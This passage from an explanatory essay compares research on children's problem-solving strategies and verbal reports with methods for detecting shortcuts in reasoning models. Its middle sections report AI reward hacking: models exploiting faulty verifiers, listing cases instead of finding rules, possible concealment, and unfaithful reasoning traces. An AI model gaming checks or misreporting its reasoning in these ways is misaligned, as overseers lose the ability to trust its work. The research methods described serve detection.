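| 0.10 | Always correct | Always the side with more weights | Rule II |
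| 0.50 | Always correct | The side with the larger sum | Addition |

The child in this example always uses the same formula, and only one number in it changes. Rule assessment would still classify the answers under three different rules, with some mixed answers in between. The formula can't produce Rule IV, because it adds weight and distance, while the torque rule multiplies them.

A researcher could still separate the formula from Rule II by using a larger scale, because two procedures that agree on every problem in a test can disagree on numbers outside its range. With three weights on the first peg on the left and two on the eleventh peg on the right, a child using Rule II will say left, because three is more than two. With an importance of 0.10 for distance, the score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so a child using the formula will say right.

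Children seem to be sensitive to the size of the difference between the two torques. In 1986, Ferretti and Butterfield found that children were more often right when the difference was larger. The same child could therefore appear to use a more advanced rule on a test with larger differences. Siegler's rules don't predict this, since Rule I ignores distance however large the difference is. But Schmidt and Ling reproduced the effect with a decision tree, a set of explicit if-then tests that a program learned from examples. So the effect is evidence against Siegler's four rules as he stated them, but not against rules in general.

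### Do children change rules suddenly?

Defenders of rules have looked for evidence that would be harder to explain by graded knowledge. Jansen and colleagues list several signs of real rule use. A child's answers should match a rule's predictions and show the same pattern in different parts of a test, solution times should fit the rule, and the change to a new rule should be abrupt. They concluded that Rule I meets all these criteria and Rule II meets most, although children who seemed to use Rule II took unexpectedly long over conflict problems, where following the rule means ignoring distance. They doubted that Rule III is a rule at all, because children's answers were less regular and the change from Rule II seemed gradual.

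The main evidence of abrupt change comes from an experiment that Jansen and van der Maas reported in 2001, with 314 children aged 6 to 10. The children answered nine distance problems in which the difference in distance grew from one peg to five and then shrank again. A large difference might prompt a child using Rule I to notice distance. A child who had switched to a new rule should keep answering correctly as the difference shrank, while a child who was simply responding to large differences should stop answering correctly at the same point where correct answers had started.

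Schapiro and McClelland then gave similar problems to an extended version of McClelland's network. They added random variation and let the network shift its attention between weight and distance after each answer, in whichever direction made that answer more definite.

| Pattern | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers become correct and stay correct | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Correct answers continue to a smaller difference than the one where they started, then stop | 2.2% | 2.0% |
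| Correct answers start and stop at the same difference | 3.5% | 5.5% |

Jansen and van der Maas had treated the pattern in the middle row as sufficient evidence of an abrupt change, but the network produced it through small adjustments about as often as children did. Only seven children showed it. The top row, with 26 children, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Half of these children got only the first problem wrong, which a single slip could explain. Nine children showed the same pattern on a control series in which only the shade of the weights changed, while the distances stayed the same.

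The short tests before and after this series are better evidence for sudden change. Of the children whose score on the first test matched Rule I, 54 improved. Schapiro and McClelland emphasize that 31 of them reached only an intermediate score, as one would expect from gradual learning. But the other 23, or 43%, went straight to the score that Rule II predicts or higher. In the network, only 11% of such improvements skipped the intermediate scores. So some children probably start to take distance into account quite suddenly. Even an intermediate score doesn't prove that a child's knowledge is graded, because the child could change rules partway through a test.

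Schapiro and McClelland accept that some people use explicit rules, especially those who multiply weights by distances. They also concede that the network could imitate the answers of a child who adds weight and distance, but would not predict the solution times of a child who adds them step by step. The disagreement is now mainly about how many children use explicit rules and at what stage. It is hardest to settle for children between Rules II and IV, whose answers are least consistent.

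### How the test affects the errors

The answer may also depend on how children take the test. Hofman and colleagues compared the paper test with a balance game on Math Garden, an online learning site. The game gave children 20 seconds per problem, told them at once whether they were right, and rewarded fast correct answers. A model with distinct rules best fit the paper test data. The best model for the game data had four classes. None of them matched a known rule, and in most of them children did better when the torques were further apart. The formula for graded knowledge gave a similar result. On paper, 36% of children responded only to the number of weights, compared with 4% in the game.

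Time pressure and feedback may have led children to rely on rough impressions, but Hofman and colleagues didn't design the study to test this, and the two groups also differed in age and experience. Many of the online players had practiced a lot (those who had played before averaged about 800 earlier problems), yet no class in the game used Rule IV reliably. The comparison is good evidence that a rule found under one set of conditions may not appear under another, but it doesn't show which condition matters.

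The answers a study offers can also hide errors. Almost all studies let children choose between left, right and balance, so a child can't give a physically impossible answer. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, instead asked 40 children over video what each side of the beam would do. Nine of the 20 children aged four and five made at least one impossible prediction, usually that both sides would go down, but none of the 20 aged nine and ten did. The younger children predicted impossible downward movements more often when the beam had a bell below it to ring, which suggests that an irrelevant feature of the apparatus influenced them.

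Filion and Sirois conclude that some young children don't understand that the beam is a single rigid piece. With the usual three choices, such a child would have to pick a physically possible answer, and the researcher might mistake it for a guess or the use of a rule about weight. But the new format may have caused some of the errors, because asking about each side separately could encourage a four-year-old to think of the sides as separate objects. Filion and Sirois similarly suggest that children may have given the beam two actions because they had to give two answers.

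## Diagnostic problems for reasoning models

Siegler could infer children's rules because the children got many balance scale problems wrong. Strong reasoning models make so few mistakes on ordinary problems that their errors may show no pattern. On a test of 24 problems, the length Siegler used, a model with 98% accuracy would average about one mistake every two tests. Its answers would fit both the intended method and any shortcut that works on those 24 problems. A researcher therefore needs problems on which the suspected shortcut fails.

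Testing a model on new problems of the same kind may not show whether it learned a robust strategy or a shortcut. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models on either a benchmark's training problems or its test problems. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger model's test score rose from 68.8% to 74.04% after training on the training problems and to 74.00% after training on the test problems. When the model was instead trained to imitate stored answers, it scored 23.6% and 64.2%, respectively. Reinforcement learning may have taught skills that apply equally well to both sets of problems, but a shortcut that works on both sets would produce the same result.

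They also trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on increasingly different ones. The larger model gained about 7 percentage points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each test set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems and is weak evidence of harm. Still, the gain shrank as the problems became less similar, which suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to the training problems.

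### Working out what each strategy predicts

Suppose a developer trains a model on multiplication with a verifier that, like one Zhang and colleagues used, accepts the right answer or any multiple of 5. A researcher first lists procedures that could earn the reward. The model could multiply, as intended. It could answer 10 to every problem, or multiply and then round to the nearest multiple of 5. It could also multiply on some attempts and answer 10 on others.

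The researcher then writes down the answers they expect each procedure to give on particular problems. Suppose that multiplying gives the right answer in 90 of 100 attempts, that two of the ten wrong answers are multiples of 5, and that the errors are too large for rounding to correct. Each cell below gives the expected number of right answers, wrong multiples of 5, and other wrong answers, in that order.

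| Strategy | 17 × 6 = 102 | 17 × 5 = 85 | Rewarded attempts at 17 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 90 / 2 / 8 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 92 |
| Always answering 10 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 |
| Multiplying half the time, answering 10 otherwise | 45 / 51 / 4 | 45 / 51 / 4 | 96 |
| Multiplying, then rounding | 0 / 100 / 0 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 100 |

The rewards hardly distinguish the strategies, so the researcher has to score the answers against the true products rather than use the faulty verifier. The choice of problem also matters. On 17 × 5, a model that rounds is right as often as one that multiplies. A test of only such problems would not reveal the shortcut, just as a balance scale test can fail to reveal the use of addition if addition solves every problem on it.

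For a model that sometimes multiplies and sometimes answers 10, the researcher can estimate how often it takes the shortcut:

m = w + (1 − w) × s, so w = (m − s) ÷ (1 − s)

where w is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, m is the observed share of wrong multiples of 5, and s is the share that multiplying alone would produce. In the table, m is 0.51 and s is 0.02, so w is 0.49 ÷ 0.98, or 0.5. The researcher could estimate s from a comparison model trained with a sound verifier. It would be risky to assume that slips fall evenly on all numbers, because a model that guesses at a hard problem may favor round ones.

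A model that uses the shortcut half the time overall might choose between the strategies at random on every problem, or it might multiply whenever the numbers are small and take the shortcut whenever they are large. Siegler had one answer from each child to each problem, but a researcher can give a model the same problem many times. If multiplying produces a wrong multiple of 5 on 2% of attempts, it would produce three or more such answers in ten attempts less than once in a thousand tests. Ten attempts at each problem would therefore show fairly well which ones the model uses the shortcut on.

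The hardest step is listing the shortcuts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or ruin its performance. In one of the experiments it describes, by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%. When this kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. So a researcher should start by listing the verifier's consistent errors. A verifier that accepted one in five wrong answers at random would accept about as many ordinary mistakes as the multiple-of-5 verifier, but it would give the model no strategy to learn.

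### Testing one output on two versions of a task

Helff and colleagues applied the same reasoning to commercial models in their train experiment. The tasks come from SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) built in *SLR* to test whether models can work out a general rule from examples. Each task describes several trains, whose cars differ in color, length and other features, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model must write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that is true of every eastbound train and false of every westbound one.

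In a simple task, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model could also write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, which repeats the examples without explaining them. A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label will accept both answers.

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing distinguishes robust strategies from shortcuts by renaming the trains t1 and t2 and giving the cars new names, while keeping every color and direction the same. The original and renamed versions are isomorphic, meaning they have the same logical structure. Helff and colleagues check the model's one output against both.

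| Output | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Trains with a red car go east | Pass | Pass |
| train0 goes east, train1 goes west | Pass | Fail |
| Trains with a blue car go east | Fail | Fail |

An output counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. Researchers don't need to see the reasoning trace, which is useful because companies often hide it. The method only works on outputs that apply to more than one case, such as a rule or a program. It can't test a single answer, such as 102 for 17 × 6.

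Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on hardest 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
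| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0–14% | 0 | 0 |

(For GPT-5-mini at high effort, the counts by difficulty add up to 83, not 84.)

Shortcuts were common enough to reverse the ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. GPT-5-nano found a real rule for only 3% of the hardest tasks but listed cases on another 74%. A verifier that checked only the labels would have scored it at about 77% on those tasks and GPT-5 at about 50%.

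Across all models, 458 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the tasks and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5-nano produced most of them, but the pattern also holds for GPT-5-mini at high effort, which produced only one shortcut in the easier half. Models seem to list cases mainly when they can't find a rule.

Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of their extra reasoning to find ways to exploit the verifier. GPT-5-mini, though, seems to have used more of it to solve the tasks. Between low and high effort, the number of hard tasks it solved with a real rule rose from about 20 to 110, while the number of shortcuts on those tasks rose from 0 to 59. Shortcuts may also have increased because a model that reasons briefly submits a wrong rule without detecting the error. With more reasoning, it may check the rule against the examples, find that it fails, and list the cases instead.

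### Did RLVR cause the shortcuts?

None of the eight models without RLVR took the shortcut, but they differ from the other models in many other ways. All but 13 of the roughly 500 shortcuts came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The three Ministral models, which reason at length but had no RLVR, wrote valid Prolog only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to list cases successfully.

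GPT-4o, an older model without RLVR, solved only 1% of the hardest tasks and always wrote valid Prolog, yet it never listed cases. So failing to find a rule doesn't lead every model to the shortcut. RLVR doesn't always lead to it either. OLMo-3 32B had RLVR, reasoned at great length and failed nearly all the hardest tasks, but it never listed cases. OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning under the same setup, listed cases 13 times in 1,000. This fits the idea that continued training strengthens the shortcut, although the effect is small.

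The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. Only the verifier differed. It rewarded one copy for labeling the trains correctly under their original names and the other for labeling them correctly under new names. The researchers tracked both scores for both copies, each out of 10 points. In the first copy, the scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score under the original names kept rising while the score under new names leveled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

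The faulty verifier probably caused the gap, since chance differences between two training runs seem unlikely to produce one this large. Renaming the trains during training removed the incentive, so the experiment also offers a practical remedy. The experiment doesn't establish where GPT-5-mini learned to list cases. The OLMo copies trained on this task, whereas GPT-5-mini may have learned a more general habit of satisfying the examples it can see, perhaps from programming tasks with visible tests.

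Listing cases looks much more like a fallback than a misreading of the instructions. GPT-5-nano did it on none of the 250 easiest tasks and 184 of the 250 hardest, whereas a misreading should affect easy tasks too. A misreading is still possible, because the sample prompt that Helff, Omar and colleagues print asks for the shortest correct rule, and a model could take a list of facts to be the shortest answer since it has no conditions. But the prompt also requires a rule with a variable for the train and a body stating the conditions, and a list of facts does not have that form.

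Some outputs kept the required form. In one, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several cars that it named. Helff and colleagues find this version particularly worrying because it resembles a real rule, and suggest that training may reward concealment. The model may equally have been following the prompt's instructions on form, so the output alone is weak evidence of concealment.

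An experimenter could test the misreading explanation by telling the model that its rule must also work for other trains. If the model had found the real rule but misread the task as allowing a list, it should now give the rule, and its score under new names should rise. If it had listed cases because it couldn't find a rule, it should now submit a wrong rule or give up, and its score should stay about the same. If it still lists cases, it has probably learned the shortcut firmly enough to use it despite a clear instruction.

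The renaming test detects only answers that depend on names, and Helff and colleagues used it only on trains. If every eastbound train in a task happens to have a short third car, a rule about short third cars will survive any renaming, even if the intended rule was different. In the first five of the benchmark's 20 levels, eastbound and westbound trains differ only in features relevant to the intended rule, which largely prevents such accidents. From the sixth level on, the program that generates the tasks picks the other features at random. To find rules that fit by accident, a researcher would have to generate new trains from the intended rule and check the model's output against them. A rule that fails this check is still a correct answer to the question the model received, which was only to separate the trains it was shown.

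### Why failing a changed problem need not mean a shortcut

Renaming doesn't change the difficulty of a logic task, because a program does the second check. If a model has to solve the changed problem itself, it may fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how consistently 18 recent models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four questions, each made up of an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Every model attempted every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The paper also estimated the chance that a model would get 16 attempts in a row right, four at each question in a group. For the same five models, this averaged 86%.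 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on single tries and 63% on the stricter measure.

Even rare errors can cause a large drop like this, because one failure in 16 is enough to spoil a group. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models had learned particular versions of the questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 95.6% would have given it 16 right answers in a row only 49% of the time. It actually scored 80.5%, because many of its errors were repeated failures on the same questions.

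The failures also didn't fit memorization, since a model that had memorized the originals should have failed mainly on the variants. The researchers wrote new originals, and in groups where the 12 best models failed at least once, the original was the hardest question about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. Different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which was probably harder for models in a way its writers hadn't intended.

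The wrong answers themselves are more informative than the score. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify them, and it attributed 73% to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Many were close, such as a count that was off by one. A model that counts every mug it sees but misses one behind another is using the right strategy and has only misperceived the picture. But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an altered condition. Those answers are much more likely to come from shortcuts. The percentages are approximate, since a second model assigned the same cause in only 84% of cases, and they describe questions that the researchers selected because at least one model got them wrong.

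When a model fails an altered riddle, the score doesn't show whether the model relied on memory or the new version was harder. A researcher should therefore decide in advance which wrong answer the shortcut would produce. If the model gives the original riddle's textbook answer, it probably relied on memory. If it gives some other wrong answer, the alteration may just have made the riddle harder.

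Changing the reasoning effort can also help find the cause. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its stricter score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions. The score rose only from 67% to 70% on visual questions, where more reasoning does little if the model has misread the picture.

People are poor judges of which changes to a problem will affect a model's accuracy. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were hard for models. A researcher who considers a change trivial should therefore test it on a comparison model that could not have learned the shortcut. If that model's accuracy falls just as much, the change has probably made the problem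 harder.

### Children and models with unfamiliar alphabets

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared language models with children and adults on "abc changes to abd" puzzles like those Mitchell and Lewis had used. They gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then equivalent puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. The puzzles came with the alphabet written out in order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

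| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did far better than the children on the Latin puzzles, but every model got worse as the alphabet became less familiar, while the children did equally well with all three alphabets. The children evidently had a method that didn't depend on knowing the letters, even though they often made mistakes with it.

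Stevenson and colleagues then checked whether the models had the skills the puzzles require. They showed each model an alphabet and asked which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly on this test with the invented symbols, so it may have failed the puzzles only because it couldn't work out the order of the symbols. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on this test with all three alphabets, yet its puzzle scores still fell. A similar decline can therefore have different causes in different models, and researchers need to test the component skills separately to distinguish those causes.

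In further tests of single rules, the models had no difficulty repeating a letter in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet's order. In the invented alphabet, they struggled with rules that required moving back one place or forward two. This suggests that they depended on familiar sequences, in which the next letter is the easiest to produce.

Some answers scored as wrong may follow a consistent rule, so a researcher should count them separately from other errors. If "ab" changes to "acc", most people would change "gh" to "gii", moving the last letter on by one and doubling it. A solver could also replace the last letter with "cc" and answer "gcc". Children and adults almost never did this, but the models did so in 5% to 21% of their answers. Stevenson and colleagues scored these answers as wrong but acknowledged that they could be considered correct.

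The comparison was also unequal because the children could take time to look back at the alphabet, while the models could write at most ten tokens, too few to count along it before answering. The results are good evidence of what these models could do when answering immediately, but weak evidence about reasoning models.

More recent results show that not all language models have this weakness. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models 1,200 similar puzzles in a scrambled version of the Latin alphabet. In half of the puzzles the letters were neighbors in that alphabet, and in the other half they were two places apart. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort solved 99% of the first kind and 97% of the second, while GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 30%. All the puzzles used the same scrambled alphabet and none used invented symbols,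 so they may have been easier to transfer to than the hardest puzzles in the study with children.

For the weaker models, this test still produces a useful pattern of errors. Qwen3.8-27B solved 63% of the puzzles with letters two places apart, but only 3% of those that required it to find and replace a letter that broke the sequence. GPT-5.4 made just 21 mistakes in 1,200 puzzles, spread over six types of task. To test whether it uses a particular shortcut, a researcher would need new puzzles on which that shortcut gives a recognizable wrong answer.

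## When people's reports of their strategies can be trusted

Researchers can also ask people how they solved a problem. The reply can identify the strategy used on a single trial, even when the answer is correct and the solution time fits several strategies. Siegler relied on such replies in his study of children's addition and checked them against solution times. Psychologists have argued for decades about when to trust these reports, and their findings are a useful starting point for judging what reasoning models write about their own work.

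Whether a report can be trusted depends on its *veridicality* (whether the reported strategy matches the one the person used) and *reactivity* (whether asking for a report changes the strategy). A veridical report can still mislead if asking for it changed the strategy. For example, a child who normally remembers that 8 + 5 is 13 might count it out because an adult is about to ask for the method. The report "I counted" would then be true, but it would give the wrong impression of how the child adds when nobody asks.

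### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people can report what they have paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory, which holds only a few items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might attend to 315, the product of 7 and 45, on the way to 765, and could report that step. Someone who recalls the answer to 3 + 4 from memory has nothing to report except the numbers and the answer. Practice can also make steps impossible to report, because people stop attending to the intermediate results of a procedure once it becomes automatic.

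People's reports are also more reliable right after a short problem, when much of what they attended to is still in mind. Someone asked "How did you do these?" after a long series of problems has to search long-term memory, and may instead work out a plausible answer from general knowledge of how such tasks should be done.

Whether a report can be trusted also depends on how the request is worded. People who think aloud say what they are already attending to, which may slow them down but shouldn't change their method. People who have to explain or justify each step must attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change what they do. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review article, describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies that supports this distinction. On average, thinking aloud did not affect performance, while giving explanations improved it, although according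 to the review the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task. People can also answer yes to a leading question, such as "Did you use this subgoal?", without remembering anything, so a subgoal they mention unprompted is better evidence.

Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed to show a mismatch between what people did and what they said while doing a task. In that study, people stated the rule they were following as they sorted illustrated cards. When the experimenters rewarded correct statements, people stated a correct or closely related rule on 92.8% of trials but put the card in the right place on only 76.8%. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment and found that the rules were ambiguous for some of the cards. People who had been told the rules misplaced just as many cards. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would.

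### When people invent reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When asked why they did something, people often infer a plausible cause and report it, which psychologists call confabulation. Such a report is right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

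In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected word, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they said, for example, that their mother used Tide. When the experimenters asked about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But depending on the word, the number who agreed ranged from zero to 244% of the number estimated to have been influenced, so even these reports look like guesses.

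Nisbett and Wilson also cite an experiment from 1931 in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, often within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

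The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, which is most of what Ericsson and Simon say people can report. The stocking study tested whether shoppers could report something else, the effect of position on their choices. That effect appears only when one compares many shoppers' choices, so no shopper could have remembered it. *Telling Just What We Know* argues similarly that skeptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and the 2025 article applies this argument to the stocking study.

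But if this defense is right, and people can report their steps but not what prompted them, they may describe a procedure accurately and leave out the cue that led them to it. Maier's subjects could say that they had tied on a weight and swung it, but most couldn't say where the idea came from. A report is therefore better evidence of whether someone counted or remembered than of whether an accidental cue influenced the answer, which is an important limit when the suspected strategy is a shortcut.

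### Reports about arithmetic

In most arithmetic studies, researchers ask about steps, often immediately after each problem, so Ericsson and Simon's account predicts fairly accurate reports. Robinson (2001), in *The validity of verbal reports in children's subtraction*, tested this with first-, third- and fifth-graders solving simple subtraction problems. Some children reported their strategies while they worked, some afterward, and some not at all. The last group provided a baseline for measuring reactivity, the effect of reporting on performance. The reports were mostly accurate, and asking for them had few effects on performance.

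In 2001, Kirk and Ashcraft found that instructions favoring one strategy changed which strategies adults reported using for simple arithmetic. The adults may have switched methods, or they may have described the same methods differently. Solution times can help distinguish these explanations. People who switch from recall to counting should slow down, especially on larger numbers, whereas a change in description alone shouldn't affect their times. Either way, the experimenter can't assume that the reported mix of strategies is the one people would normally use.

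Asking for reports may also affect some people more than others. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, gave 64 adults single-digit multiplication problems with instructions to be fast or to be accurate, and asked half of them to report their strategies. These requests most influenced the adults who were less fluent in arithmetic. Comparing skilled and unskilled groups could therefore exaggerate the difference between them, as *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* warns.

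Kirk and Ashcraft called for a better method, and Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol tried to provide one in *Retrieval or non-retrieval strategies in mental addition*. Their method did not rely on people's reports or on how long they took to solve the sums. After each sum, they showed people a number and asked whether it had been part of the problem. They reasoned that calculating in several steps would weaken the memory of the original numbers, so people who had calculated should recognize them more slowly than people who had recalled the answer. The results agreed with earlier research based on reports, which found that adults do not always recall the answers to medium-sized sums, though highly skilled adults can.

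The new test also has problems. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, repeated it but sometimes asked whether the number was odd or even, which doesn't require remembering the sum. People were still 162 milliseconds slower after adding large numbers than after comparing them, compared with 390 in the memory test. Up to about 40% of the apparent memory effect may therefore have come from switching tasks after a hard sum. In later experiments, the memory test also failed to detect that people use step-by-step procedures more often for simple addition than for multiplication. Metcalfe considered this a serious failure of the test, but much of the evidence for that difference comes from people's reports, so someone who distrusts reports need not accept the conclusion. Any single measure used in place of reports would raise the same question of whether it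 can be trusted.

### Children who changed strategy before they said so

The most informative case is when times and reports disagree consistently. On a problem such as 18 + 5 − 5, a child can add 5 and subtract it again, or see that the two fives cancel and answer 18 immediately. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, studied how second-graders discover the second method. They called it the shortcut strategy, but it is robust in the sense used here because canceling works on every problem of this form.

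*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes a study in which researchers tested 39 German children and kept the 31 who did not use canceling in the first session. The children had one session a week for eight weeks. In four of the sessions, one group saw only problems that could be solved by canceling, while for the other group only half of the problems could. After every problem, the children said how they had solved it. The researchers combined these reports with video recordings and solution times.

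| Solution time | Visible or audible calculation | What the child reported | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | Yes | Adding and subtracting | Calculation |
| 4 seconds or less | No | Adding and subtracting | Unreported canceling |
| 4 seconds or less | No | Neither adding nor subtracting | Reported canceling |

(Some children added the first two numbers and then gave the answer without subtracting. Others reported canceling but took longer than four seconds. The researchers classified both separately.)

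Almost 90% of the children used canceling before they first reported it. In the group that saw only suitable problems, children used unreported canceling 80% of the time over the three trials just before their first report of canceling, compared with 9% of the time over the whole experiment. Solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before a child first used unreported canceling to less than 3 seconds on that trial.

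The second average had to be low because the researchers counted a trial as canceling only if it took four seconds or less. The 12-second average is more informative because it makes it unlikely that these children had just been getting faster at calculating. An occasional lucky guess or quick calculation could still be misclassified as canceling, but these errors should be scattered over the experiment rather than concentrated just before the children began to report the new method. The 9% figure overstates the contrast somewhat because it includes later trials on which children canceled and said so.

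A lack of vocabulary can't explain the delay either. According to *Unconscious Insights*, which describes the same experiment, 80% of the children reported canceling within five trials of first using it. They could evidently describe the new method, but for a few trials they kept describing the old one.

A computer model of the discovery that Siegler later built with Roberto Araya suggests a more charitable reading of these reports. In the model, canceling interrupts a calculation that has already begun, and the interruption comes earlier with practice. A child who said "I added and subtracted" may therefore have started to add, in which case the report was incomplete and not simply false. The model can report a strategy only when its number of uses multiplied by its average duration passes a threshold, so a two-second strategy needs four times as many uses as an eight-second one. The researchers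 designed the model to reproduce these findings, so its success doesn't confirm the explanation. The explanation does fit Ericsson and Simon's view that people have trouble reporting steps that pass too quickly for attention.

The experiment also shows why a child's report of canceling would not be enough to show that the strategy is robust. In the last session, the children saw some problems, such as 18 + 5 + 5, where canceling gives the wrong answer. Those who had practiced only on problems where canceling works used it more often on these problems too. A child who answers 18 whenever the last two numbers match, without looking at the signs, has learned a shortcut that works only while every problem has the same form. That child and one who had checked the signs could both truthfully report "I didn't need to add".

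### Checking a report

A recording alone can sometimes show that a report is wrong. In Siegler's study of how four- and five-year-olds discover the min strategy, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. They may have described their usual method without noticing that they had just done something new. Without the recording, the researchers would have dated the discovery too late.

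Children's reports of their strategies usually match the visible or audible signs, when there are any. *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic* (2008) compared the reports of 59 second- and third-graders with an observer's judgments. Agreement was 0.948, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement is less convincing on trials without such signs, because an observer can't tell whether a child remembered the answer or counted silently.

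For those trials, the researcher needs solution times. Even one time can contradict a report, as when a child answered in three seconds but claimed to have done a calculation that usually took 12. A time that fits the report is much weaker support, because another strategy might take equally long. Over many trials, both times and errors should follow the pattern expected from the reported strategy. Jolles (2015), in *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, checked the reports of 106 Dutch children this way and found them largely consistent with the known patterns of speed, accuracy and errors.

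The instructions should not suggest that one method is better, and the question should ask what the person did on the problem just finished, not why. Researchers can check whether even neutral questions change performance by including a group that gives no reports, as Robinson did. This check matters most when the same person reports repeatedly. Jay (2012), in *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols*, points out that research on reactivity has paid little attention to repeated questioning. In Siegler and Stern's experiment, being asked about every problem may have helped children notice that they were canceling. If so, children who are not questioned might use the new method for longer before they could describe it.

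## What a model's reasoning trace shows about its strategy

A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can help produce it, because each token a language model generates depends on the text before it. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 45 might write that 7 × 45 is 315 and later add that number to 450. The trace is therefore partly a report and partly the work itself. This makes it more like a child's written working than a child's reply to "How did you do it?", which usually comes after the answer and can't affect it.

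An experimenter can change a written step to test whether it contributed to the answer. If the experimenter replaces 315 with 325 and the model then answers 775 instead of 765, the model was using that step. Lanham and colleagues made similar changes to Claude models' traces in 2023. They found that the trace's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

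Text can also help a model without describing what the model is doing. Quanta Magazine reports that in a 2024 experiment, strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. Extra tokens give a model more computation regardless of their content, so a trace's effect on the answer is not evidence that the trace is faithful.

### Why outcome rewards don't make traces faithful

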